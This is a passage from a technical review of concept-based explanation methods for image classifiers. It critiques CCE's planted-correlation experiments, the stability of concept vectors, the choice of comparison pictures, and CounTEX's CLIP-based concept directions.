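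Scores can also cancel each other out. Moving 2 units along grass and −1.2 units along green raises the grass margin by only 1.28 and leaves the green margin unchanged. A reader who sees "add grass, remove green" would probably conclude that the picture was too green, even though the calculation kept green constant.

A stricter version of CCE could apply the limits to the final margins:

d<sub>i</sub><sup>min</sup> ≤ m<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub> · d<sub>j</sub> · (c<sub>i</sub> · c<sub>j</sub>) ≤ d<sub>i</sub><sup>max</sup>.

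With a linear head, the problem would still be convex, but clamping each score separately would no longer be enough to enforce the limits. Not every side effect would be a mistake, since real grass is usually green.

Abid and colleagues acknowledge that concept vectors can resemble each other. On skin photographs, CCE sometimes suggested water or ashcan, perhaps because these vectors were close to skin textures for which the bank had no concept. The researchers expect practitioners to discard such suggestions easily. That is reasonable for ashcan, but a wrong concept that sounds medically plausible would be much harder to notice.

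Bender and colleagues remove the overlap with orthogonal Procrustes alignment. They start from images annotated for every concept and compute a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors whose readings match the annotations as closely as possible. Moving an embedding along one of these vectors leaves the readings of all the others unchanged. The drawbacks are that the method needs these annotations and forces the vectors to be perpendicular even where the network encodes two concepts in similar directions. Like CCE, it keeps each edited quantity within the range observed in real data, but Bender and colleagues point out that this does not constrain the edited embedding as a whole.

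### Detecting a concept and encoding it

CCE uses each concept vector both to detect a concept and to add or remove it, but the direction that best detects a concept may be a poor one for adding or removing it.

In an invented two-dimensional example, adding a concept to an image raises the first number of the embedding by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. The concept's encoding direction, which is the direction embeddings move when the concept appears, is therefore (1, 0). Both numbers also vary for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as lighting. Each has a variance of 4, and they tend to rise and fall together, with a covariance of 3.

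A classifier that uses only the first number will often mistakenly detect the concept in brightly lit images. Subtracting part of the second number can improve detection, even though the concept has no effect on that number, because it cancels much of the variation the two numbers share. The best linear detector has the direction (0.8, −0.6). Along this direction, the two groups are 1.6 apart with a standard deviation of 1.06, compared with a distance of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis.

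Using the detecting direction to shift the embedding can produce two opposite errors:

- Suppose the log-odds of the correct class equal the second number. The concept's real appearance does not change them. Moving 2 units along (0.8, −0.6) lowers them by 1.2, so CCE could recommend removing a concept that has no influence on the output.
- Suppose the log-odds equal 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. The concept's real appearance raises them by 1.2. A move along (0.8, −0.6) changes them by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 per unit, so CCE would give the concept a score of zero.

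In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) prove that correlated noise has this effect on concept vectors. If two directions separate the group averages equally well, training favours the one along which the data vary less, even if it deviates from the encoding direction. Their proof covers logistic regression and, for data that a flat boundary separates perfectly, support vector machines. They also show that logistic regression weights change in the wrong direction when features are rescaled. If the values in one dimension become 1,000 times larger, the concept's effect there grows equally, but the classifier's weight shrinks to a thousandth. Rescaling the features before training helps, but Pahde and colleagues report that researchers commonly omit this step.

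They fix this by subtracting the average embedding of the pictures without the concept from the average embedding of those with it, a calculation with no settings to tune. In the two-dimensional example this gives (2, 0), which is the correct direction, because the unrelated variation averages out.

### How well the difference of averages works

To test this, Pahde and colleagues inserted timestamps into pictures of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and changed individual parts of computer-generated birds. The difference between the embeddings of the two versions of a picture is the true direction, the one in which the concept moved the embedding. In VGG16, an older image network, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's vector at all 13 layers they tested and on all three datasets. The support vector machine was better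 at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Both results agree with the theory.

The effects on explanations varied more. In the bird dataset, a single part such as a yellow beak defines each class and all other parts are random, so a network has to rely on that part and TCAV should report a strong influence. With the difference of averages, TCAV reported full influence for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while the usual concept vectors gave weaker results. On ResNet18, the architecture in CCE's main experiments, every type of vector achieved a perfect score. This is only partly reassuring for CCE, because TCAV counts the signs of the slopes, while CCE also depends on their size.

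Pahde and colleagues then used the vectors to repair networks that had learned to rely on an artificial timestamp or on brightness. They continued training with a penalty on sensitivity along the concept vector and measured accuracy on test pictures that all contained the artefact:

| Network | Artefact | No repair | Support vector machine | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
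| VGG16 | Brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18 | Timestamp | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | Brightness | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The difference of averages gave the better result in five of six cases. For ResNet18 with timestamps, however, the repair also reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 0.84 to 0.76, and for brightness the support vector machine did better. Pahde and colleagues suspect that other useful signals correlate with the brightness direction in that network.

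The main weakness of the remedy is that it removes only variation unrelated to the concept. If the example pictures of snow also contain more mountains than the comparison pictures, the difference of averages will include mountains. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future research. They also advise keeping the classifier's vector for determining whether a concept is present.

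### Separate directions for reading and writing

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn an encoding direction and a decoding direction for every concept. They model the embedding of an image patch as a sum of encoding directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept, plus unrelated variation and a constant. A decoding direction can measure the strength of its concept without interference only if it is perpendicular to the unrelated variation and to the encoding directions of all other concepts, but it need not be parallel to the encoding direction of its own concept.

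Their method needs no labelled examples. It groups patch embeddings into clusters and takes a decoding direction from each cluster's boundary. It then estimates the encoding direction from how embeddings change as the reading gets stronger. This step uses only patches in which the detector finds the concept, because some concepts exclude each other. A patch that shows a car does not show a tree, so comparing patches with and without cars would mix "less tree" into the direction for car.

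Another term in the training objective pushes each concept's decoding direction to be perpendicular to the encoding directions of the other concepts. This handles overlap less restrictively than making all concept vectors perpendicular. Grass and green can have similar encoding directions, as long as adding one does not change the value decoded for the other.

Doumanoglou and colleagues first tested the method on artificial eight-dimensional embeddings with three concepts and two sources of unrelated variation. It recovered the encoding directions and estimated concept strength, which ranged from 0 to 5, with a typical error of 0.06. Without the perpendicularity term, the error rose to 0.31 and the encoding directions became less accurate, but the detectors still identified every concept perfectly. High detection accuracy, which CCE checks with a threshold of 0.7, therefore does not guarantee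 that a direction is suitable for adding a concept.

The true directions are unknown for real networks, so Doumanoglou and colleagues altered pictures step by step to strengthen a detector's response and compared the resulting movement of the embeddings with the estimated encoding direction. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the estimated directions had a cosine above 0.7 with the movement. The researchers consider this sufficient, but a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. In the two-dimensional example, the detecting and encoding directions have a cosine of 0.8, and that difference was enough to turn an effect of 1.2 into zero. The altered pictures also depend on the detector under test, so the comparison shows that the two directions in a pair correspond to each other, but not that they represent the concept a person would name.

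The method also lacks one of CCE's advantages, because users do not choose the concepts in advance. An automatic procedure names them afterwards by comparing the detectors with an annotated dataset. For 512 pairs learned from ResNet18, it found 407 interpretable detectors covering 269 concepts.

CCE could keep its user-chosen concepts but use the classifier's vector c<sub>i</sub> only to measure margins and set limits, and shift the embedding along an encoding direction s<sub>i</sub>, such as the difference of averages. With a linear head, the effect of a concept on class k would then depend on s<sub>i</sub> · a<sub>k</sub> instead of c<sub>i</sub> · a<sub>k</sub>. Doumanoglou and colleagues already use this product of class weights and encoding direction to measure how a concept relates to a class. The limits would also need adjusting, because a unit step along s<sub>i</sub> changes the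 concept's own margin by c<sub>i</sub> · s<sub>i</sub>, which is 0.8 in the two-dimensional example. How often this would change the concepts that CCE lists for real errors is an open question.

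## Experiments with planted correlations

The algebra shows which list of scores CCE favors, but not whether that list identifies the feature that caused the network's error. Checking this requires errors whose cause is known in advance. Abid and colleagues produced such errors by building a spurious correlation into the training data of 20 networks, and the results are the main quantitative evidence for their method.

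Each network sorts photographs into five classes: cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant. The photographs show animals in different settings and with different objects, and come from a collection that Abid and colleagues identify in their slides as MetaShift. In each of the 20 scenarios, one class appears in training only with one incidental concept, so that all dogs are in snow, for example, or all cats are next to a keyboard. The class is dog in nine scenarios, cat in seven, bird in two, and bear and elephant in one each. For each scenario, the researchers took a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet and retrained its final layer on 750 images, reaching a validation accuracy of at least 0.7 every time.

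For each scenario, they then collected 50 images that the network misclassifies and that show the affected class without the planted concept, such as dogs on a lawn. CCE ranks all concepts for each image. Precision@3 is the share of images for which the planted concept ranks in the top three.

### Comparison with other methods

| Method | Mean Precision@3 |
|---|---|
| CCE | 0.95 |
| Single-concept score | 0.91 |
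| CoCoX, re-implemented | 0.73 |
| CCE on a control network | 0.04 |
| Random choice of concepts | 0.02 |
| Sensitivity score | 0.003 |

The planted concept had a median rank of 1.85 under CCE and 2.00 under the single-concept score, averaged over the scenarios. On the control network its median rank was 32.3, and in a random order it was 82.65, about the middle of the list.

Counting the first three concepts raises CCE's precision somewhat. Abid and colleagues report lower precision when only the first one or two count, mostly because related concepts come first. In the dogs-in-snow scenario, "muzzle" and "dog" sometimes rank first and second. Adding "dog" to an image of a dog that the network failed to recognise is bound to help, but it doesn't help a developer find the cause. The informative concept may therefore come only third.

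CoCoX's score of 0.73 is hard to interpret because Abid and colleagues had to implement the algorithm themselves. The public CoCoX repository didn't contain it, and the CoCoX paper didn't list its settings. Their reimplementation uses the same type of solver as CCE and lets concepts change by degrees, whereas the original switches each one fully on or off. It also searches all concepts at once, while the original considers only those chosen for the predicted and correct classes. The comparison therefore shows that CCE does better than one adaptation of CoCoX, but the original might have scored higher or lower.

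### The sensitivity score

The result for the sensitivity score is much stranger. A result of 0.003 corresponds to about three successes in roughly 1,000 images, fewer than the 20 or so expected from random choice, even though the sensitivity score uses the same concept vectors and network as CCE.

One score succeeds in 91% of cases and the other almost never, but the infinitesimal step used to compute a slope can't explain much of that difference. When one wrong class holds nearly all the remaining probability, the linear head behaves much like one with two classes, so the single-concept score ranks the concepts by their slope multiplied by the largest observed margin d<sub>max</sub>. The two rankings can then differ only because of d<sub>max</sub>.

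Differences in d<sub>max</sub> could in principle produce this gap. Suppose snow has a slope of 0.5 and a largest margin of 4, so that a full unit adds 2.0 to the log-odds. A concept with a slope of 0.6 and a largest margin of 3 adds 1.8, so it ranks above snow in the sensitivity ranking but below it in the single-concept ranking. The planted concept would miss the top three almost every time only if at least three such concepts existed in practically all 20 scenarios.

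A simpler possibility is that the program measured the slope for a different class. Abid and colleagues' formula for this baseline doesn't specify which class's probability it uses. If it used the class that the network wrongly predicted, snow would have a strongly negative slope and rank near the bottom of the list. Multiplying the slope by d<sub>max</sub> and ranking the concepts again would show which explanation is right. Until someone does this, the 0.003 is weak evidence that slopes are unsuitable for finding spurious correlations.

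### Joint and single-concept scores

The joint optimisation adds little in this experiment. CCE has higher precision in six scenarios, the single-concept score in seven, and they tie in the other seven. Most of the difference in the averages comes from the scenario of dogs with chairs, where CCE reaches 0.98 and the single-concept score 0.36. Without this scenario, the averages are 0.943 for CCE and 0.936 for the single-concept score.

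The single-concept score uses no search, penalties or validity constraints. The main result mostly confirms that a large step along a concept vector reveals what the final layer has learned. It provides less evidence about the components that CCE adds to this simple test.

The roughly 1,000 explanations also amount to far fewer independent tests, because the success rate mainly reflects 20 sets of retrained weights. All 20 networks share the same inner layers and concept bank.

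### The control network

To see how often CCE would name the same concepts without a planted correlation, Abid and colleagues trained a control network on random samples of the animals in many settings and gave it the same test images. In 17 of the 20 scenarios, CCE never ranked the planted concept in its top three for this network. This is good evidence that most of CCE's successes came from the planted correlations rather than from a general tendency to name those concepts.

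The other three scenarios are birds with water (0.66), dogs with horses (0.50) and cats with cabinets (0.18). For birds, CCE names water in 66% of the images even though nobody planted that correlation, compared with 96% after planting. Birds often appear near water in ordinary photographs, so the control network may have learned the same correlation from them. The "water" vector may also respond partly to something else in pictures of birds. The per-scenario values for the control network average 0.067, not the 0.04 in the summary table, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

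*Probing the Probes* (2025) makes the second possibility more plausible. It finds that classifier-based concept vectors often separate the example pictures very accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. It shows this by comparing ordinary concept vectors with deliberately misaligned ones, trained to detect those accompanying features. A planted-correlation experiment is unlikely to expose a vector that relies on such features, because they usually appear in the planted images too. For example, a "snow" vector that mostly responds to winter landscapes would still score well on a network trained on dogs in winter landscapes.

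### Detection and the size of the reliance

High precision means that CCE reliably finds the planted concept, not that the network depends heavily on it. Abid and colleagues also measured how accurately each network classifies 50 images with the planted concept and 50 without it, so CCE's precision can be compared with the network's dependence on the concept.

| Class and planted concept | Accuracy with concept | Accuracy without | Drop in points | CCE Precision@3 | Single-concept Precision@3 |
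|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, snow | 76% | 12% | 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cat, keyboard | 96% | 46% | 50 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Cat, mirror | 86% | 40% | 46 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dog, water | 82% | 40% | 42 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Dog, bed | 86% | 46% | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dog, grass | 96% | 56% | 40 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Bear, chair | 82% | 44% | 38 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Bird, water | 78% | 42% | 36 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Dog, horse | 70% | 36% | 34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
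| Cat, computer | 100% | 68% | 32 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Cat, bed | 84% | 54% | 30 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Cat, book | 90% | 64% | 26 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Cat, grass | 72% | 46% | 26 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Dog, sand | 66% | 42% | 24 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Dog, fence | 74% | 52% | 22 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Dog, chair | 74% | 54% | 20 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Dog, car | 86% | 66% | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cat, cabinet | 80% | 62% | 18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
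| Bird, sand | 78% | 66% | 12 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Elephant, building | 82% | 72% | 10 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The elephant network's accuracy falls by only 10 points when the building is missing, yet CCE identifies "building" for every misclassified elephant. The network for dogs with grass loses 40 points and has the lowest detection rate. Over the 20 scenarios, the correlation between the drop in accuracy and CCE's precision is about −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few scenarios. Most precision values are close to 1, which also makes a relationship hard to detect.

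It isn't clear that the network learned the planted correlation between elephants and buildings. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), which plants incidental sounds in audio recordings, counts a shortcut as learned only if the model does significantly better on test data with the sound than without it. The difference between 41 and 36 correct answers out of 50 for elephants would fail this test (p ≈ 0.23), as would the difference between 39 and 33 for birds with sand (p ≈ 0.18). The networks may still rely slightly on buildings and sand, but Abid and colleagues count a detection as correct just because they planted the correlation.

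The drop in accuracy is also an imperfect measure, because dogs photographed with chairs may be easier to recognise than other dogs, perhaps because they are closer to the camera. The audio study can check for such differences because it also tests models trained on clean data on both test sets. A similar comparison for the 20 image scenarios would need the control network's accuracy on the same pictures with and without each concept.

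The two measures give different results because Precision@3 depends only on rank. The planted concept has to rank above at least 165 of the 167 others, but the margin doesn't matter. "Building" can come first for elephants because no other named concept separates elephants more strongly from the other four classes. But the bank contains concepts similar to "grass", such as "field", which may take over part of its role in the explanation.

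### Why scores are not effect sizes

The scores themselves can even get smaller as the network's reliance on a concept grows. For the invented zebra, a unit of stripes raised the log-odds by 4, and the optimal score was 1.14. Take a second network that starts with the same log-odds of −1 but depends twice as much on stripes, so that one unit adds 8. The search now settles where

8(1 − p) = 0.11, and so p = 0.986.

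This corresponds to log-odds of 4.27 and a stripes score of (4.27 + 1)/8 = 0.66. The second network relies more on stripes, so it needs fewer of them to correct the error. Even if its log-odds started lower, at −3, the score would be only 0.91.

The single-concept score does rise when the reliance doubles, but only slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73 for the two networks that start at −1, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Neither measure is suitable for comparing how strongly two networks depend on the same feature.

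In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this question for other concept methods. They placed a solid block of colour in a fixed position in the training images, with a different colour for each class. They varied the share of images with a block from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and trained a separate classifier for each share. The more a classifier relies on the blocks, the less it should rely on real features such as glasses or hair, so a good method should give those features smaller scores on average.

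Tokas and colleagues then correlated the average size of the scores with the gap in accuracy between clean images and images with blocks. A strong positive correlation would mean that the scores rise with the classifier's reliance on the blocks. For TCAV, the correlation was 0.27 on celebrity faces and −0.42 on everyday scenes, neither statistically significant. They also tested three versions of post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which imitate a classifier with a simpler model built on concepts and treat its weights as importance scores. Their correlations were −0.84, 0.71 and 0.66 on faces but −0.28, −0.62 and −0.63 on scenes.

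Their own method, which hides the region showing a concept and measures the change in the output, reached 0.85 and 0.82. The comparison may favour it, since hiding a region is similar to removing a colour block. TCAV also counts only the signs of slopes, so there was little reason to expect its scores to shrink. The experiment doesn't test CCE, but it shows that a method can rank concepts even when the size of its scores isn't meaningful.

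Researchers who generate counterfactual images faced a similar problem earlier. They usually trained a classifier on faces in which smiling and gender were correlated, then checked whether the altered images revealed the correlation. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) questions this test and proposes one that also considers the correlation's strength. The new test compares how strongly two attributes change together across the explanations with their correlation in the labels. CCE could be tested similarly by comparing its scores for snow with the actual share of dogs in snow.

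### Weaker correlations

Training data in which every dog is in snow are unrealistic, so Abid and colleagues repeated the experiment with the planted concept in only some of the training images. When at least about 20% of the training images contained the concept, CCE identified it in a majority of the scenarios.

This is encouraging for practical use, because a method that worked only with perfect correlations would miss most real ones. However, the result is uncertain for the same reason as the one for elephants and buildings. When four fifths of the training dogs are not in snow, the network has many examples from which to learn what dogs look like without it. CCE may then name snow because the final weights retain a slight association, even if a particular error has another cause. Comparing accuracy with and without the concept, at each share of training images that contain it, would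 help to show whether the correlation causes the errors.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses such a design for a different kind of explanation, which traces errors to training images. It plants a patch in small photographs of dogs, ships and cars at four rates. At each rate it measures accuracy on dogs without the patch and on ships with it, and separately checks whether the explanation highlights the patch. The ships show whether the patch makes the model more likely to label another class as "dog". The 20 CCE scenarios include no equivalent test, such as one on cats in snow.

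### When the planted concept is not in the bank

A developer looking for an unknown flaw can't be sure that the concept bank contains the right concept. Abid and colleagues therefore deleted the planted concept from the bank in all 20 scenarios and averaged the ranks of the remaining concepts over 50 errors. The clearest substitutes for the deleted concepts were sofa, bedclothes and headboard for dogs with beds; bus, headlight and motorbike for dogs with cars; and cow for dogs with horses.

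Other lists hardly support the view of Abid and colleagues that such hints appear in almost all scenarios:

- For elephants with buildings, CCE lists horse, cow, pedestal, car and bucket.
- For cats with mirrors, it lists inside arm, headlight, door frame, countertop and bathtub, which might suggest a bathroom but not a mirror.
- "Airplane" appears in all four scenarios with water or sand, perhaps because such pictures have wide, open backgrounds.

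Someone who already knows which concept is missing can easily see hints of it in the lists. A fairer test would ask people who don't know to guess the concept from the lists.

Some names in the bank are also misleading. Tokas and colleagues got inconsistent results with the same bank of 170 concepts, so they looked at the example pictures for the worst-performing concepts. They found 27 concepts with wrong labels and excluded them. CCE's accuracy threshold removes only two of these, mouse and awning, so 25 of the 168 concepts in its bank have wrong labels.

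Accuracy on held-out pictures cannot reveal such mistakes, because those pictures have the same wrong labels. The classifiers for "jar" and "blotchy" reach accuracies of 0.94 and 0.97, although both concepts are on the list of mislabelled ones. The classifiers presumably learned whatever else the example pictures had in common.

None of the planted concepts is among the 27 mislabelled ones, so the main result stands. The lists of substitutes are less reliable, because seven of the 20 contain at least one mislabelled concept. "Inside arm", for example, appears in the lists for five of the seven cat scenarios, and "faucet" in two. A developer who saw "inside arm" would look for arms in the training pictures, although the vector may represent something different, such as indoor scenes.

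### Two planted concepts at once

To test the validity constraints, Abid and colleagues planted two concepts for one class, for example by training a network on 50 images of dogs with water and 50 of dogs with beds. They then examined misclassified dog images that already contained one of the two concepts.

The single-concept score ranked both water and bed highly in every example shown. It therefore recommended adding water to a picture of a dog already in water. CCE ranked water lower for this picture and bed lower for a picture of a dog on a bed. Further examples, including one with horses and beds, gave the same result.

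These examples show the constraint working as intended, but they provide little independent support for the explanations. A detected concept cannot get a positive score under the default settings, so the examples mainly confirm that the classifiers detected water and beds in these pictures. Abid and colleagues judge the resulting explanations plausible, and it would certainly be odd to suggest adding more water to a picture of a dog in a lake.

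However, a plausible explanation may not be correct. The network learned from dogs with water as well as dogs with beds, so a dog in water resembles half of its training examples and shouldn't need a bed to be recognized. Something else in the picture, such as an unusual pose, may have caused the error. CCE selects the bed because adding it is still permitted and would raise the probability of "dog". The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints, because the single-concept score lacks the joint search and the penalties as well. Running CCE with and without the constraints on more images would isolate their effect.

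### Explaining a batch of errors

Abid and colleagues also ran the batch version on the errors from each scenario. It ranked the planted concept among the major causes of error, including when only some of the training images contained it.

This is the easiest case for a shared explanation, because all errors in a batch have the same planted cause. The result confirms that averaging doesn't destroy the signal. A harder test would mix errors from two causes, such as dog images that need more snow and dog images that need less blur to be classified correctly, and check whether the shared list recovers both.

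### Correlations learned by the final layer only

In all 20 scenarios the planted correlation exists only in the final layer, because the researchers left the rest of ResNet18 unchanged. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) calls this kind of experiment a frozen-probe audit. In that paper's benchmarks, a texture matches the object's class with a chosen probability during training, and the classifier is then tested on images where the texture and object indicate different classes. An experiment with frozen inner layers shows how easily a classifier can learn a shortcut from an existing representation, but not how a network would form its representation if the shortcut were present while those layers were being trained.

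This limits how far the 95% success rate generalizes. ImageNet training had already given ResNet18 separate signals for dogs and for snow, and the final layer only had to put weight on the snow signal. Training a network from scratch on dogs in snow would do less to separate the two. Its embedding might represent them along nearly the same direction. The "snow" and "dog" vectors would then almost coincide, and CCE could not distinguish a missing dog from missing snow.

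## Whether the scores are repeatable and match known class differences

All 20 networks with planted correlations shared one concept bank, so those experiments do not show whether CCE would rank the concepts the same way with different example pictures. Kim and colleagues, who developed CounTEX as an alternative to CCE, tested this by learning the concept vectors twice. They also compared both methods' explanations with lists of features that distinguish one animal from another.

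### Learning the same concepts twice

Kim and colleagues learned a vector for each of CCE's 170 concepts from 30 positive and 30 negative pictures drawn at random from the original example sets, then learned a second vector from another random draw. The two vectors for "stripe" had a cosine of 0.73. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the vectors were similar but far from identical. Such differences were common among the 170 concepts. When CCE explained the same predictions with each set of vectors, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was very low.

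CCE can amplify such differences. New example pictures can change a concept's unit and permitted direction, and a slight change in the concept's effect can determine whether it gets a score.

The main message of an explanation can stay the same even when the rank correlation is low. The correlation covers every concept in the bank, and CCE gives most of them scores at or near zero, where the order is largely arbitrary. Snow could come first in both rankings while the other concepts change places. The share of explanations that keep the same top three would be more informative for a developer and directly comparable with Precision@3.

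The test also used fewer pictures than CCE's default of 100 per side, at which Abid and colleagues found that most concepts exceed the accuracy threshold. A rough calculation shows how much this might help. Suppose each learned vector consists of a fixed direction plus an independent random error, and r is the variance of the error divided by the squared length of the fixed part. The cosine between two such vectors is then about

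1 / (1 + r).

A cosine of 0.73 implies r = 0.37. If the variance is inversely proportional to the number of pictures, using 100 pictures per side would reduce r to 0.11 and raise the cosine to 0.90. That estimate may be too high. If both draws came from a pool of only 100 pictures per side, they shared about nine pictures on average, which made their vectors more similar than vectors from two fresh collections would be. Allowing for this overlap lowers the estimate to about 0.84.

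The result for 30 pictures is more relevant to the skin-disease classifier. Abid and colleagues used only 25 pairs of pictures for each of its eight additional concepts, except skin hair, which had 10. If those concepts behaved like stripes, the same calculation without the overlap would give cosines of 0.69 for 25 pairs and 0.47 for 10. Some concepts may be easier to learn, such as blur, which the researchers added to the pictures artificially, but nobody can tell from the accuracy of a single vector.

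### How variability depends on the number of random pictures

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study the common case where concept pictures are scarce but random comparison pictures are plentiful. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a concept vector learned by logistic regression falls in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random pictures grows and the concept pictures stay fixed. Ten times as many random pictures therefore reduce the variance to a tenth and the typical deviation to about a third. They also derive similar results for support vector machines and for the difference of averages, the method that Pahde and colleagues recommend.

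To check the theory, Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300. At each value they learned 50 vectors from different samples of a pool of 1,000 images, summed the variances of all coordinates, and repeated the procedure ten times. They fitted the curve a/N + b to the results, where b is the variance that remains however many images are used. The values below come from the curves for the third block of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, averaged over the concepts striped, zigzagged and dotted.

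| Method | Fitted curve | N = 30 | N = 100 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5.58/N + 0.064 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Linear classifier with hinge loss | 2.12/N + 0.538 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Difference of averages | 4.13/N + 0.000 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Support vector machines minimise the hinge loss, so the middle row comes closest to CCE. In that row, going from 30 to 100 random pictures reduces the variance by only 8%, compared with 52% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference of averages. Wenkmann and Garreau expect some settings to approach the 1/N rate slowly, because their theory describes very large N. If CCE's vectors behave like those in the middle row, the estimated cosine of 0.90 for 100 pictures is too high. However, Wenkmann and Garreau measured an inner block of a different network, and they found that the constants vary considerably with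 the layer and the training settings.

With more random pictures, the variance of TCAV scores often fell at first and then levelled off. A TCAV score counts the pictures with a positive slope, and a tiny change in the vector can reverse the sign of a slope close to zero.

CCE has a similar threshold in its validity constraints. Suppose a zebra photograph has an average stripes margin of 0.1, and the margin varies across draws of random pictures with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the classifier marks stripes as absent in about 37% of draws, and CCE may add stripes only in those draws. Using ten times as many random pictures would reduce the standard deviation to 0.095, but the classifier would still mark stripes as absent in about 15% of draws.

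Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of averages, with as many random pictures as is practical, to get a stable vector. To get stable TCAV scores, they instead recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

CCE needs both a stable vector and a stable decision about whether a concept is present, so both recommendations apply. An analyst could learn 50 concept banks from different draws, explain each error with every bank, and report how often each concept reaches the top three. Since one search takes less than 0.3 seconds, this would add at most about 15 seconds per picture once the banks exist. A concept that ranks in the top three with 48 of the 50 banks deserves more attention than one that does so with 20.

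### The choice of comparison pictures

Repeated draws from the same collection reveal random variation, but they cannot show whether the collection itself is suitable. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, separate the two problems by treating the concept vector as a random quantity. For the difference of averages, they show that

mean vector = μ<sub>concept</sub> − μ<sub>other</sub>,

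covariance = Σ<sub>concept</sub>/n<sub>concept</sub> + Σ<sub>other</sub>/n<sub>other</sub>.

Here μ is the average embedding of each kind of picture, Σ describes how much individual embeddings vary, and n is the number of pictures. The covariance approaches zero only if both sets grow. If concept pictures and comparison pictures vary equally and there are 100 of each, increasing the comparison set to 1,000 reduces the total variance by 45%. Even unlimited comparison pictures would only halve it. The 1/N rule of Wenkmann and Garreau describes just one of the two sources of variation, although they found that using more concept pictures generally made the vectors more stable.

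The mean vector depends on which comparison pictures are used, however many there are. In an invented example, striped objects have an average embedding of (3, 1) and random photographs average (1, 1), so the stripes vector is the difference, (2, 0). If the analyst instead compares striped objects with indoor scenes, which average (1, 3), the vector becomes (2, −2). The cosine between the two vectors is only 0.71 because the second also points away from indoor scenes. Both vectors could easily pass a test of accuracy on held-out pictures from their own sets.

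Schnoor and colleagues demonstrate an extreme case with ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They manipulate a concept vector to move the sensitivity scores of three classes towards signs they chose in advance, and obtain different patterns for the same network. Someone could use this method to produce a misleading explanation, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the results would differ between two reasonable comparison sets, a wider question they leave to future work.

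### A green apple explained by grass

Concept pictures can also introduce a systematic error. Kim and colleagues noticed that many of CCE's example pictures for "green" include grass and that most of its pictures for "grass" are green. This makes the two concepts hard to tell apart.

They show the consequence with a photograph of a Granny Smith, a green apple, that the network classifies correctly. They used both methods to explain what would change the answer to "strawberry". CCE gave a large negative score to grass, although there is no grass in the picture. In CounTEX's explanation, the green colour contributed most. Both methods had "green" in their concept lists, so CCE could have identified it too.

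If Kim and colleagues kept CCE's default settings, the negative score means that the grass classifier labeled the apple picture as containing grass, so the validity constraint allowed CCE to remove grass. A constraint based on a faulty classifier therefore fails when a developer would need it.

More pictures of lawns would reduce random variation in the vector, but it would still mix grass with green. It would be more useful to compare grass with other green things, such as painted walls or cars, and to add dry, yellow grass to the concept pictures. The example shows that the overlap can lead to a false explanation, but it is a single case chosen by the developers of a competing method, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

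### Concept directions from text

CounTEX takes its concept directions from CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that a picture and a matching description have similar embeddings in a shared space. Kim and colleagues obtain and use a concept direction as follows:

1. They write a neutral description, "A photo of object", and one that includes the concept, such as "A photo of striped object". The wording depends on the kind of concept. Materials use "made of", for example, and scenes use "on".
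2. CLIP's text encoder converts both descriptions into embeddings. Subtracting the neutral one leaves the direction for stripes, v, which they scale to length one.
3. A small neural network, the projector P, converts the classifier's embedding b(x) into an estimate of the picture's CLIP embedding.
4. The method adds the concept directions, each multiplied by its score w<sub>i</sub>.
5. A second small network, the inverse projector Q, converts the result back into the classifier's embedding space, where the head t produces probabilities.

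The output is therefore

t(Q(P(b(x)) + Σ w<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>)).

The two projectors learn from images without labels. P learns to map the classifier's embedding of each image, b(x), to CLIP's embedding of the same image, and Q learns the reverse mapping. The researchers then train P and Q together, adding a penalty for any difference between b(x) and Q(P(b(x))), so that mapping to CLIP's embedding space and back changes b(x) as little as possible.

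To find the scores, CounTEX minimises

−ln p<sub>y</sub>(w) + 0.1 · (Σ|w<sub>i</sub>| + √(Σw<sub>i</sub>²)) + 0.1 · D(w).

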